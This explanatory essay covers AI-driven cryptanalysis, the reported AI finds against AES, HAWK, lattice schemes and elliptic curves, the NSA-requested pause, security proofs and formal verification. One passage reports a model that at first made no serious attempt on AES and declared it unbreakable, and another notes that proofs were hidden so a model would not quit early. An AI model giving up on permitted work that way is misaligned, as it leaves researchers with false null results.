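The AES attack is a much smaller step. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its type on seven rounds, mainly because the attacker no longer has to guess one value out of 256. The attacker must still get the cipher's user to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which nobody could do. The margin in rounds is the same as it was in 2000.

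At first the model made no serious attempt, and wrote that it had found nothing because AES is "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher told it to look for new ideas, and over the next three days sent only three substantive messages, mostly encouragement. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, it would have counted as another null result in AES's favor, with hardly any searching behind it. A cipher's reputation can evidently discourage a model from running the tests that are supposed to justify that reputation, and it may discourage people too.

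Anthropic also reported early results on other weakened ciphers:

| Target | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | As many messages, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs, 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop |
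| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has been studied far less than AES, and the model improved on earlier attacks against it by a much larger factor. Against three other much-studied designs, including SHA-1, the gains were less than tenfold. Similarly, between curl and radare2, the more heavily tested program yielded fewer new finds. But Anthropic did not list the schemes on which the model made no progress, so the table can't show how often much-studied or less-studied ciphers would withstand attack.

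Checking the results took longer than finding them. Anyone can run the HAWK code to see whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack cannot be run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

### The lattice papers of November 30

Four months later Anthropic turned to algorithms already in use. It published four papers on lattice cryptography, including a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network uses ML-KEM.

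The attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as keys get longer. But even against the lowest security levels of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. Older attacks need fewer operations, but they are also far from practical. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes the scale as "galactic". The panel expects people to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice.

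Today's margin is therefore unchanged, but longer keys would increase it less against quantum computers than designers had believed. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more efficient kind that both standards use. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that weakening the mathematical assumption behind a scheme does not necessarily break the scheme.

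The papers also report that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes with unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) is also somewhat reassured about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because the AI companies have evidently been studying both and these results were the best they found. The strength of that reassurance depends on how hard the companies looked.

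### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On December 2 the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day, in a separate statement with two other US agencies, it said these advances were not an immediate and widespread threat. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

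Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the main facts in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had been testing unreleased models and had "separately" discovered mathematical flaws in some of the algorithms that secure internet traffic. The flaws are as old as the algorithms. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November papers. The companies did not name any of the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

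Outsiders quickly suspected elliptic-curve cryptography, which the login server and most websites use to agree on keys or sign certificates. The NSA had told owners to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but it still accepted RSA. Valsorda concluded from these instructions that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm's absence from its list doesn't show that it is insecure.

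Later press reports suggest the same. On December 7, the *New York Times* reported that AI models had found a serious weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). The newspaper's sources said that exploiting the weakness would not require a quantum computer, that it affects only a weaker version of the method, and that Anthropic had known about it since at least October. Neither Anthropic nor the other company involved has confirmed any of this, and nobody has said publicly how much an attack would cost.

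The sources also said that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. If OpenAI already knew there was something to find, its success is weaker evidence of how easily a third party would find it than the companies implied by writing "separately".

Other accounts were less careful. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, first told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, then referred them to the NSA's guidelines. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

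### Whether the practice worked

Many cryptographers regard all this as the system doing its job. HAWK's weakness came to light before anyone deployed it, which is what a contest is for. If the companies' account is right, the weaknesses in current cryptography came to light through testers who reported them to the government, at a time when replacements were ready. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from the ability of systems to withstand scrutiny and to change after new discoveries. (Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

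The safety margins may have worked too. If the reports about elliptic curves are true, owners who chose the larger curves, which seemed larger than necessary, can keep using them for now. Factoring also seems to have remained hard. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, which people have studied for about 350 years.

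The same events look worse to someone who relied on the survival record. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from the 1980s, and the NSA urged people to switch to it from RSA in 2005. If it is the method in question, public attackers missed a weakness for about four decades, and AI models then found it within a few years of learning to do cryptanalysis. Many owners had taken the survival record as evidence about attackers in general, when it was good evidence only about attackers like those who had produced it.

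No one can show that friendly testers found the attack first, either. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of it. In 2015 the agency dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its approved list, and none of the algorithms it kept seem to be affected now. This is conjecture, and the NSA's worry about quantum computers at the time may explain the change instead. But the DES story shows that such a secret can last for many years, and outsiders could not tell an agency exploiting a weakness from one that had never found it.

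Both views can be right. Open testing is still the best way anyone has found to discover weak ciphers. But the company would be wrong to use 40 years without a known break to estimate the probability that its login server's key exchange will withstand a stronger attacker, unless it has some reason to think the new attacker will search for weaknesses the way earlier attackers did.

### A halt to AI cryptanalysis

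The strongest testers may now have stopped. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied. The sources said the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances, claim a right to see important findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they are restricting their models' help with new attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down.

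There is a good case for such a pause, because a working attack is dangerous if someone steals it and owners need time to replace what is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. But a pause would make the public record much less informative. To use invented figures, suppose a company sees a 50% chance that a cipher has a weakness. If the weakness exists, AI systems have a 60% chance of finding it in a year of searching, and human cryptographers have a 5% chance. If both groups search and publish, a year without a break lowers the company's estimate to 28%. If only the humans search, the estimate falls to 49%.

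The result would be the same if AI systems kept searching but the government classified whatever they found. Owners could not tell an unbroken cipher from one with a secret break, as in the years when IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis. The HAWK report gave the price, the hours and the human role, so others could judge how much effort the scheme had withstood. Even the partial secrecy of the December 5 statement prevents outsiders from making the same judgment for the newer weaknesses.

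New designs would also be tested less thoroughly, since NIST is still choosing additional signature schemes and would have to do so without the kind of tester that found HAWK's flaw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, supports leaving the decision to the government but warns that a pause creates a backlog. General AI progress continues, so attacks get easier to find while friendly researchers aren't finding them. Defenders won't know in advance what will break or when.

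It is uncertain how long a pause could keep others from finding the same attacks. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz guesses the gap is closer to 12 months. Anthropic has reportedly already paused for about two months.

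## Security proofs that rest on hard mathematical problems

For many designs, cryptographers have a record of failed attacks and also a proof, called a security reduction, that anyone who broke the design could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. The proof covers every attacker with a given amount of computing time, including one whose methods nobody has imagined, provided the problem really is hard. The company's three testers could never support a claim that broad. The company still depends on decades of failed public attacks, but mainly attacks against a few problems that many designs share.

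### Turning a forger into a problem solver

The login server proves its identity by signing data with a secret key. Full-domain hash, a textbook method for this, is based on RSA. The server publishes an exponent e and a very large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can raise a number to the power e and keep the remainder after dividing by N. Recovering the original number, the remainder's e-th root, is called the RSA problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to do it without the primes.

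To sign a message, the server hashes it and uses the primes to take the e-th root of the hash. A browser checks the signature by raising it to the power e and comparing the result with the message's hash.

Suppose someone has a forger, a program that can request signatures on messages of its choice and then produce a valid signature on a new one. The reduction builds a second program, the solver, around it:

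1. The solver receives a random number y and must find its e-th root without knowing the primes.
2. It runs the forger and answers its requests in place of the server.
3. When the forger needs the hash of a message, the solver picks a random number r and returns rᵉ. It can now sign that message, because r is the e-th root of the hash.
4. For one message, chosen at random in advance, the solver returns y as the hash.
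5. If the forger signs that message, its signature is the e-th root of y, and the solver has its answer.

The forger can't tell which message is special, because y looks as random as the other hashes. If it asks for the hashes of q messages in all, it has a 1 in q chance of picking the special one for its forgery. Therefore

chance of solving the RSA problem ≥ (chance of forging a signature) / q

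An RSA solver built from a signature forger takes only slightly longer to run than the forger. The argument doesn't depend on how the forger works, so even an AI system far beyond human skill that could forge signatures would give its operator a way to solve the RSA problem.

In the third step, the solver makes up the hashes as it goes, but a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run. The proof therefore assumes an ideal hash function, called a random oracle, whose outputs are random and available only on request.

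### A proof that loses 40 bits

A scheme has k bits of security if breaking it takes about 2ᵏ steps. If an attack works only one time in a thousand, cryptographers multiply its number of steps by a thousand.

By the usual estimates, the RSA problem with a 2,048-bit key has about 112 bits of security. If a forger computes the hashes of 2⁴⁰ messages (about a trillion), the solver is 2⁴⁰ times less likely to succeed than the forger. The proof then guarantees only that forging takes at least 2⁷² steps, rather than 2¹¹², and a rich attacker could manage 2⁷². To get a guarantee of 112 bits from this proof, the company would need a key long enough that solving the RSA problem takes 2¹⁵² steps, which means well over 3,072 bits.

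Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses little and loose if it loses a lot. A loose reduction doesn't show that an attack exists, and no known attack exploits the gap in full-domain hash. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who analyzed the scheme in the 1990s, also designed a variant called PSS with a nearly tight proof.

Sometimes the lost bits are a real weakness. In *Another Look at Tightness* (2011), Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar examined message authentication codes, short tags that two parties compute with a shared key to detect tampering. The natural proof for a system with many users loses a factor equal to the number of keys, and a known attack gains the same factor. Suppose 2⁴⁰ keys of 128 bits are in use and the attacker sees each key's tag for the same message. She tries keys at random until one produces any of those tags, which takes about 2⁸⁸ tries instead of 2¹²⁸.

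### Secrecy without a hard problem

The security of the one-time pad doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. With letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, subtracting 26 if the sum exceeds 25. With the key QXBM, the message STAY becomes IQBK.

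An attacker with unlimited computing power can try all 456,976 four-letter keys. The key QXBM gives STAY, WCGG gives MOVE, and every other four-letter string also appears exactly once. Because all the keys were equally likely, the ciphertext gives her no reason to prefer one message to another. She learns only the message's length, however intelligent she is. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949.

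The proof covers only secrecy. An attacker who already knows that the message is STAY can intercept it, work out the key and send CLWQ instead, which the receiver will decrypt as MOVE. Unconditional protection against forgery also exists, but it uses up more secret key.

The proof also assumes that nobody uses a key twice. If the sender encrypts both STAY and MOVE with QXBM, the attacker can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages. She can then guess a likely word in one message and see whether it produces sensible text in the other.

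Soviet intelligence made the mistake of reusing one-time pad pages during the Second World War. Its clerks turned messages into numbers with a codebook and then added numbers from the pads. In early 1942, with the German army close to Moscow, the pads' manufacturer printed about 35,000 duplicate pages. American codebreakers started work on the traffic in 1943, in a project later named Venona, and soon found the duplicates. By the time the project ended in 1980, they had read all or part of nearly 3,000 messages, which helped to expose the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. They read about half of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but less than 2% of those from 1942. Shannon's proof still applies to any message whose pages the Soviets used only once.

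Few organizations use one-time pads, because the two sides must first exchange a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send. The login server would need to deliver a new pad to every employee by some other secure route, so it instead uses cryptography whose security rests on hard mathematical problems.

### An error in the proof of OCB2

A reduction gives no assurance if the proof is wrong. OCB2 uses a block cipher such as AES to encrypt messages and detect tampering. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that forging a message would require breaking the underlying cipher, and it became an international standard in 2009.

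In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu of NEC showed that an attacker who sees one OCB2-encrypted message of a suitable form can forge another almost every time, with hardly any computation. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to reading messages. The flaw was in how OCB2 uses one component, not in the underlying cipher. OCB2 uses that component in two ways, and the theorem about it holds only if the two uses never share certain values. The last block of an OCB2 message violates this condition.

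Rogaway is one of the founders of this style of proof, and the paper was public for 14 years. The attack needed only a few operations, so the proof's limit on computing time was irrelevant. An attacker who is better than human reviewers at finding mathematical mistakes may find more such cases.

### What the proofs about WPA2 left out

A correct proof can also describe a different situation from the one attackers face. When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm who the other is.

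In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that contradicts neither property. The laptop starts using the key when it receives the third message. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth, it sends the third again. Many devices responded to the repeated message by installing the same key again and resetting the counter that kept each packet's encryption different. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the fourth message. The laptop then encrypted new packets with the same stream of key material as old ones, the mistake that the Venona codebreakers exploited.

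The attacker never learned the key. The proof had modeled how the two sides agree on the key but not when a device installs it, so it did not cover a device installing the same key twice. By 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger knew what the model was missing. They built a more detailed one that included installation and proved that the repaired protocol resists attacks of this kind.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

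The assumption that a problem is hard can also be false. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the best-known hardness assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. The puzzle lists conditions with at most three parts each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all.

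Trying every true-or-false assignment to the n variables of a 3-SAT problem takes 2ⁿ steps. According to Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, an algorithm from 1985 needs about 1.618ⁿ. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ, as listed in *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page from a catalog of open problems. For 100 variables, that progress reduced the work from about 2⁶⁹ steps to 2³⁹, but the work still grew exponentially with n. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

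Researchers had good reasons to believe this, but they had no proof. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow defended using such assumptions because the field lacks the tools to prove strong limits outright. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, a stronger version of ETH, but he did not expect anyone to disprove it soon.

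An internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The model wrote about 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process. OpenAI published its own refutation, with a computer-checked proof, on October 26, shortly before Anthropic's paper appeared. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

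2 to the power O(n × log log n / √log n)

The factor that multiplies n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no constant c can work, and SETH is also false. Following the proof turned out not to require superhuman mathematics. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days, and by late November, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed to an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had used ChatGPT extensively.

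The steady improvement from 1.618ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ had given no sign of this. It measured how far people had got with existing ideas, much as a cipher's security margin does.

### What the refutation means for cryptography in use

The new algorithm doesn't break any deployed cipher. Its running time becomes competitive only on enormous puzzles, because the shrinking factor shrinks so slowly. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the formula would not beat 1.307ⁿ until a puzzle had about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, and the real constants are far worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no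 version will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles.

The result also leaves open whether P equals NP. If they are equal, computers could solve 3-SAT, and every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. That would undermine nearly all cryptography except the one-time pad. Fortnow points out that the algorithm doesn't speed up other famous hard problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

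The security proofs for deployed algorithms assume that particular problems, such as the RSA problem, are hard for randomly generated keys. They don't assume ETH, which concerns the hardest puzzles. Cryptography also doesn't require problems that take exponential time to solve. Factoring has had faster algorithms for decades, which is why RSA keys are so much longer than AES keys.

A large body of theory did lose its support. Researchers had proved that many problems are hard if ETH or SETH is true. Those proofs no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard, although they may still be. Some experimental cryptography relied on this theory. For example, researchers had designed puzzles for proving that a computer has done a certain amount of work, and SETH was a main reason to believe the puzzles had no shortcuts.

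The case of elliptic curves is less clear-cut. Three papers have since described faster-than-exponential algorithms, based on the new methods, for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, the problem an attacker must solve to get a secret key from a public one. Until then, the best known attack on well-chosen curves took exponential time when run on ordinary computers. Kanno, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), applied the procedure from one of the papers to P-256, a common 256-bit curve, and found that a single step would take far more work than the entire standard attack, which needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. Kanno therefore sees no reason to lower the security estimate for P-256, but does not rule out that someone will speed the method up. Nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are related to it.

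ETH was an asymptotic assumption, which describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger without limit. The company needs a concrete assumption about one size, such as "nobody can solve the RSA problem for this 2,048-bit key in fewer than 2¹¹² steps". An asymptotic assumption can fail while a concrete one still holds, and this is now the case for the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the problem no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, even though the attack is impractical. The reduction for ML-KEM is still valid, but owners must now rely on estimates for specific key sizes.

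The refutation also gives owners reason to be less sure of other assumptions that rest mainly on experts' failure to disprove them. ETH had been open for 27 years, even though disproving it would have brought fame. A few days before the lattice results came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would take "astonishing" good luck for every current protocol to survive AI mathematicians unharmed. Still, an owner can't estimate from one refutation how likely the RSA problem is to be broken.

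### Koblitz and Menezes against provable security

Cryptographers debated the value of these proofs long before AI models could attack them. Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a series of critical papers with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They preferred the term "reductionist arguments" because "proof" suggests certainty to people who buy security products. They also complained that researchers advertised loose reductions without adjusting key lengths, and that few people checked long proofs carefully.

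One example is OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. Companies adopted it partly because of its security proof. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other researchers repaired it for RSA, but the new reduction was much looser.

A second example was more damaging, because a proof had encouraged a designer to remove a safeguard. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a modified version of the key-agreement protocol MQV. He argued that its proof made it unnecessary to check whether the other party's public key was valid, which saved time. Menezes then described attacks that could recover a user's secret key when the check was missing, and found the mistake in the proof. (He had a stake in the matter, since he is the M in MQV.)

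Oded Goldreich defended the field in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), accusing the pair of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding its theoretical work. He also recognized that some proofs have limits. In 1998, he, Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi had shown that some artificial schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, by Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, gives a more practical defense of proofs. Designers rely on assumptions with or without a proof, but writing one forces them to state those assumptions and define "secure". Other people can then study the assumptions and compare them with those behind rival schemes.

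Trying to prove a protocol secure can also reveal a flaw before the protocol is in use. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues analyzed a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that now protects most web traffic, together with a planned feature. They found that an attacker could impersonate a user, and the designers fixed the problem before they finished the standard.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since both want tight, correct proofs and neither thinks a reduction guarantees security. They disagree mainly about what happens when people rely on proofs. Koblitz and Menezes expect false confidence, while their opponents expect designers to make fewer mistakes. HMQV is evidence for the first effect and TLS 1.3 for the second. Nobody has compared the failure rates of similar schemes with and without proofs, which would be the best way to settle the question.

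Security proofs matter more against a much stronger attacker, but so do errors in them. The reduction for full-domain hash rules out every way of forging signatures, however clever, that doesn't also solve the RSA problem or exploit the real hash function. But a stronger attacker would also be better at finding an error like the one in OCB2, which human readers missed for 14 years. Cryptographers can guard against such errors by having a computer check each step of a proof. Gilles Barthe and colleagues had done this for full-domain hash by 2009 and for OAEP by 2011. The checked proofs still assume a random oracle and a hard RSA problem.

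## Proofs that software and AI models meet a specification

In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and proves that the program meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every step of the proof. A correct proof holds for every input the specification covers, however clever the attacker who chooses it.

Suppose the login server sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user name, in positions 0 to 63, and the specification forbids it to write anywhere else. The code rejects any name longer than 64 bytes. It then copies the n bytes of the name one at a time, using a counter i that starts at 0 and stopping when i reaches n. The proof shows that i ≤ n ≤ 64 at the start of every pass:

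1. At the start, i is 0, and the length check has ensured that n is at most 64.
2. A pass runs only while i is less than n, so it writes to a position between 0 and 63.
3. The pass then adds 1 to i, which still can't exceed n, so the condition holds for the next pass too.

These three steps cover all of the roughly 10¹⁵⁴ possible 64-byte names. If the programmer had forgotten the length check, nobody could have completed the first step.

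### The seL4 kernel

Australian researchers proved that seL4, a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, meets its specification. A kernel has complete control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can defeat every defense that runs on top of it.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that connects three versions of the kernel. The abstract specification, at 4,900 lines, sets out what each request to the kernel does but not how. The executable specification, at 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third version is the C code. The researchers proved that the C code can do only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification can do only what the abstract one allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) summarizes later work that extended the proofs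 down to the machine code and up to security properties, such as preventing one program from changing another's data without permission.

The 2009 proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Most of the proof effort went into more than 150 conditions, such as i ≤ n ≤ 64, which the kernel must preserve whatever a program asks it to do.

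Before serious work began on the proof of the C code, student projects and moving the kernel to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security flaw. The students weren't hunting for flaws, so professional testers would probably have found more.

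If the assumptions of the seL4 proof hold, a program running on seL4 cannot crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop, overflow its buffers or subvert it with malformed requests. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those no person would think of, so this is true whether the attacker is a student or an AI system far beyond human skill.

The developers publish their assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

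| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines (on ARM processors) are correct |
| Hardware | The processor works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles caches and similar parts of the processor correctly |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state |
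| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally |
| Direct memory access | No other device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Information channels | The model includes every route by which a secret could leak (needed only for the confidentiality proof) |

A proof's trusted computing base is the hardware, software and assumptions that it relies on but does not verify. If each of the seven assumptions independently had a 1% chance of being false in a way that an attacker could use, the chance that at least one was false in that way would be 6.8%. Proving more about the C code would not reduce that chance.

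The specification can be wrong too. Klein and colleagues accept that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they say the specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, and easier to reason about.

### What testers found in verified software

CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine code. The proof that this translation preserves a program's meaning took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

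CompCert's wrong-code errors came from its unverified front end. The team also found that CompCert's mathematical description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, but another tool caught the resulting errors. By early 2011, the developers had a version in which about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong-code errors.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, programs that keep several computers in agreement. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

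In April 2026 a researcher tested lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the proof would not lead the AI model running the test to give up early. Sixteen fuzzers then ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

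The test found two flaws. One was in the unverified part of the program that reads archive files. It used the content size stated in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. If n was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then write far past the end of the reserved space.

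One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing the compressor's output gives back the original data, for any data under one gigabyte. Even a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the compressor didn't produce, which are the ones an attacker would send.

The seL4 project reports no violations of the proved properties in more than 15 years of use, but it does report small defects in every class of unverified kernel code.

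These null results for verified code are stronger evidence than most because the unverified code next to it served as a positive control, showing that the tools could find flaws. Csmith found errors in every other compiler it tested, and the fuzzers that found nothing in lean-zip's verified code found a flaw in the runtime beneath it. The control isn't perfect, because unverified code may contain flaws that are easier to find.

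### When the processor differs from the model

Every proof about software relies on a simplified description of the machine. Most such descriptions leave out the timing differences that Spectre exploits. Suppose a program checks that a number x is within the length of a list, reads entry x, and uses the value it finds to choose an entry in a table. An attacker who can run code on the same machine can steal a secret as follows:

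1. She calls the program many times with valid values of x, so the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. She sends a value of x that points past the end of the list, to a byte of the secret.
3. While the check is still in progress, the processor runs ahead. It reads the secret byte and loads the table entry which that byte selects.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but the table entry stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.
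5. She times how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. The fast one reveals the byte.

The program follows its specification throughout. The forbidden read never happens in a model that includes only the contents of memory and registers, so no proof in that model could reveal the leak.

Meltdown, published at the same time, used similar traces left in the cache to read the kernel's memory, because some processors checked permissions too late. Like Meltdown, Rowhammer works even when the software has no mistakes, but it breaks a different assumption by changing memory rather than leaking it. An attacker who repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip can change bits in neighboring rows, and one changed bit may be enough to give a program access to memory it should not have.

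Researchers are trying to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks. Sison explains that these proofs depend entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The developers would therefore have to assume more about the processor.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs used to take too much work for most software, but AI models have changed that quickly. Earlier AI systems proved 5.75% to 8.17% of a set of theorems from seL4, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). A newer system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6%. By October 2026, the system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) had solved every problem in two of five benchmarks for verified programs.

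AI agents have also verified complete systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, including its handling of several processors at once. They found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the official processor model, and one in a tool that translates that model. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and verified under one researcher's guidance. Some version of "please continue" made up 68 of the researcher's roughly 180 prompts.

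| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) | SafeJIT (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 | 6,500 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 485,000 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 | 75 |
| Time for the proof | 11 person-years, plus 9 for tools and research | 102 days, including tools | 4 weeks, including the program |
| Main result | The C code follows its specification | The kernel stays in a valid state, and certain commands produce only permitted output | The program never crashes |

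The times are not directly comparable. The theorems differ (the xv6 proof, for example, does not show that one program cannot read another's data), and a calendar day with many agents running is not a person-day. But the gap in times is too large for these differences to explain.

The saving in money may be smaller. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) put the cost of designing, writing and proving seL4 at under $400 per line, or about $3.5 million at most, excluding the one-off investment in tools. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's individual goals with AI models would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at the average price of one existing system.

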